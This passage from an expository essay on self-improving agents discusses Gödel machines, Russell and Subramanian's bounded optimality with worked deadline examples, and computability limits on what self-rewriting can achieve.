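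The machine can also change how it divides its time, but only with a proof. To end the search, it must prove that stopping is better than continuing. An axiom that sets a maximum reward can make this easy, as in the example with the lever. Without such an axiom, a searcher that cannot find proofs of useful rewrites may also be unable to prove that it should stop. OOPS has a similar problem. Schmidhuber notes that even after it has found an optimal program for all its tasks, it may waste up to half its future time looking for a faster one.

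### How long to deliberate

Any agent that has to think before acting faces the same problem. Suppose a delivery robot could save ten minutes by planning its route, but doesn't know how long the planning will take. It could first estimate whether planning is worthwhile, but that estimate also takes time, so it might ask whether the estimate is worthwhile, and so on without end.

In 1995 the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, compared four standards of rationality:

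- A perfectly rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility at every moment. Since calculating takes time, no such agent exists outside trivial environments.
- A calculatively rational agent eventually finds the action that would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program of this kind finds the right move, but may take 10^50 times too long.
- An agent with metalevel rationality chooses the best combination of calculation and action. Making that choice takes time too, and is often harder than the original problem.
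- A bounded-optimal agent runs a program that does at least as well as any other program its hardware could run.

A Gödel machine's target theorem is a metalevel comparison between adopting a rewrite now and searching for longer, counting the time the search takes. The machine avoids an endless regress of reasoning about how long to reason by starting with a fixed searcher and a fixed division of time, and changing them only after a proof. No proof has justified these initial settings, so they may be poor.

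### Choosing programs instead of actions

Bounded optimality ends the regress in a different way. Let M be the hardware, L_M the set of programs it can run, and E the environments the agent may face. If V(l, M, E) is the value of running program l, the bounded-optimal program is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L_M.

A program's value already reflects the time it spends deliberating. The agent does not have to decide how long to think about thinking, because whoever chose the program made that decision.

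One of Russell and Subramanian's examples has three decision rules. One takes 2 seconds and gives an answer of quality 0.2, another takes 5 seconds for a quality of 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds for 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere in the next 10 seconds, and a missing answer is worth nothing. Running the 2-second rule and then the 5-second rule gives an average quality of 0.25, the best possible. Running only the 7-second rule gives 0.21, because it often misses the deadline.

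Russell and Subramanian also construct a program that works without knowing the kind of deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then for 4 and 8, and keeps the best answer so far. In the example, its average quality is 0.16 on the same computer and 0.55 on one that is four times as fast. In general, it can match programs designed for a particular deadline if its computer is four times as fast, for the same reason that the doubling phases of Levin search slow it down by a factor of 4. The construction avoids Levin search's much larger factor of 1/P(p) because the designer supplies a good program for each deadline.

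Russell and Subramanian's weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, ignores constant factors in speed. A program meets it if, when run on a computer k times as fast, it does at least as well as any other program on the original computer in all sufficiently complex environments. They would be happy with such a program "unless k were enormous". Levin search can meet the standard on problems with quickly checkable answers and a best program p, but k is then as large as 4/P(p), or 5 × 10^30 for a 100-bit program. Levin search with a poor prior therefore fails their condition on k.

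Strict bounded optimality is also a stronger condition than the Global Optimality Theorem guarantees, because it requires a program to do at least as well as every other program that can run on the same hardware. The best program for a small computer with little time to run may contain no proof searcher.

Sanmay Das agrees that bounded optimality is the right goal for designing agents, but he raises two difficulties. Someone has to specify which problems the agent should expect, and it is unclear how to choose them. Even with a given set of problems, finding the best program is usually intractable. For example, there are about 10^301 programs of up to 1,000 bits. Choosing programs instead of actions therefore moves much of the computation from the agent to its designer.

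Russell and Subramanian can keep this manageable for simple designs. They consider agents that run a sequence of decision rules learned from examples. If each learned rule is within 0.02 of the best rule with the same running time, and each estimate of a rule's quality is accurate to within 0.01, the resulting program is within 0.04 of the best one. If the best program has three rules, and each condition has at most a 1% chance of failing for each rule, the guarantee holds with a probability above 94%.

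The learning in this result happens outside the agent, before it starts work. Russell and Subramanian leave open how bounded optimality applies to an agent that learns while it works, as a Gödel machine does.

### The shop that closes at half past eight

A deadline limits proof search. Suppose, for example, that the fridge is empty at 8 pm and the shops close at 8.30. The machine only has to prove that leaving for the shops now is at least as good as carrying on as before, which Schmidhuber says should in principle be easy.

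Suppose the walk takes 10 minutes, so the machine must leave by 8.20. If the searcher gets half the time of a computer that performs a billion steps a second, it has 600 billion steps. For a technique that runs for 10,000 steps, BIOPS is certain to succeed in time only if the technique's prior is at least 1 in 15 million. The technique can have at most three instructions if all 73 possible instructions are equally likely, or at most 23 if each correct instruction has a probability of one half.

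A proof that is easy for a mathematician can therefore be too hard for the machine to find by 8.20. The machine would do better with a solver that already contained the rule "if there is no food and the shops are about to close, go now". Following the rule takes almost no time, and a designer aiming at bounded optimality could include it without giving the machine a proof that the rule is useful.

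Schmidhuber suggests that people may reason about such cases similarly to his machine. He adds that people seem to handle uncertainty in a way that differs substantially from traditional logic and expected-value calculations, and he leaves open whether they are a kind of probabilistic Gödel machine.

### What rewriting cannot add

Even with unlimited time, a machine cannot solve every problem by rewriting itself. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* makes this precise for yes-or-no questions. Let A be everything the machine can consult for answers, such as a database, and let C(A) be the set of problems that some program with access to A decides correctly for every input, with no limit on running time. Every problem that a self-rewriting machine decides belongs to C(A), however often the machine changes its code or its method of changing it.

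As with the Gödel machine, one fixed program can simulate all the rewrites of a self-rewriting machine. So no such machine can solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops, for every program that has access to the same resources.

The argument has to cover how the machine chooses its programs, as well as the programs themselves. For any single yes-or-no question, either the trivial program that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no" is right. The difficulty is choosing between them, so the fixed program has to simulate that choice too.

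This limit does not restrict how much faster a machine can become. In one of the paper's examples, an agent works out answers to more and more questions and stores them in a table. It can then answer those questions quickly, although the set of problems it can solve in principle stays the same. Similarly, a learned prior adds nothing to C(A), because it is a finite table or program that the designer could have included from the start, but it can shorten a search from 10^44 years to 12 hours.

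A machine can go beyond C(A) only by gaining access to answers that programs using A cannot compute. That would change the machine's resources, but its code could stay the same.
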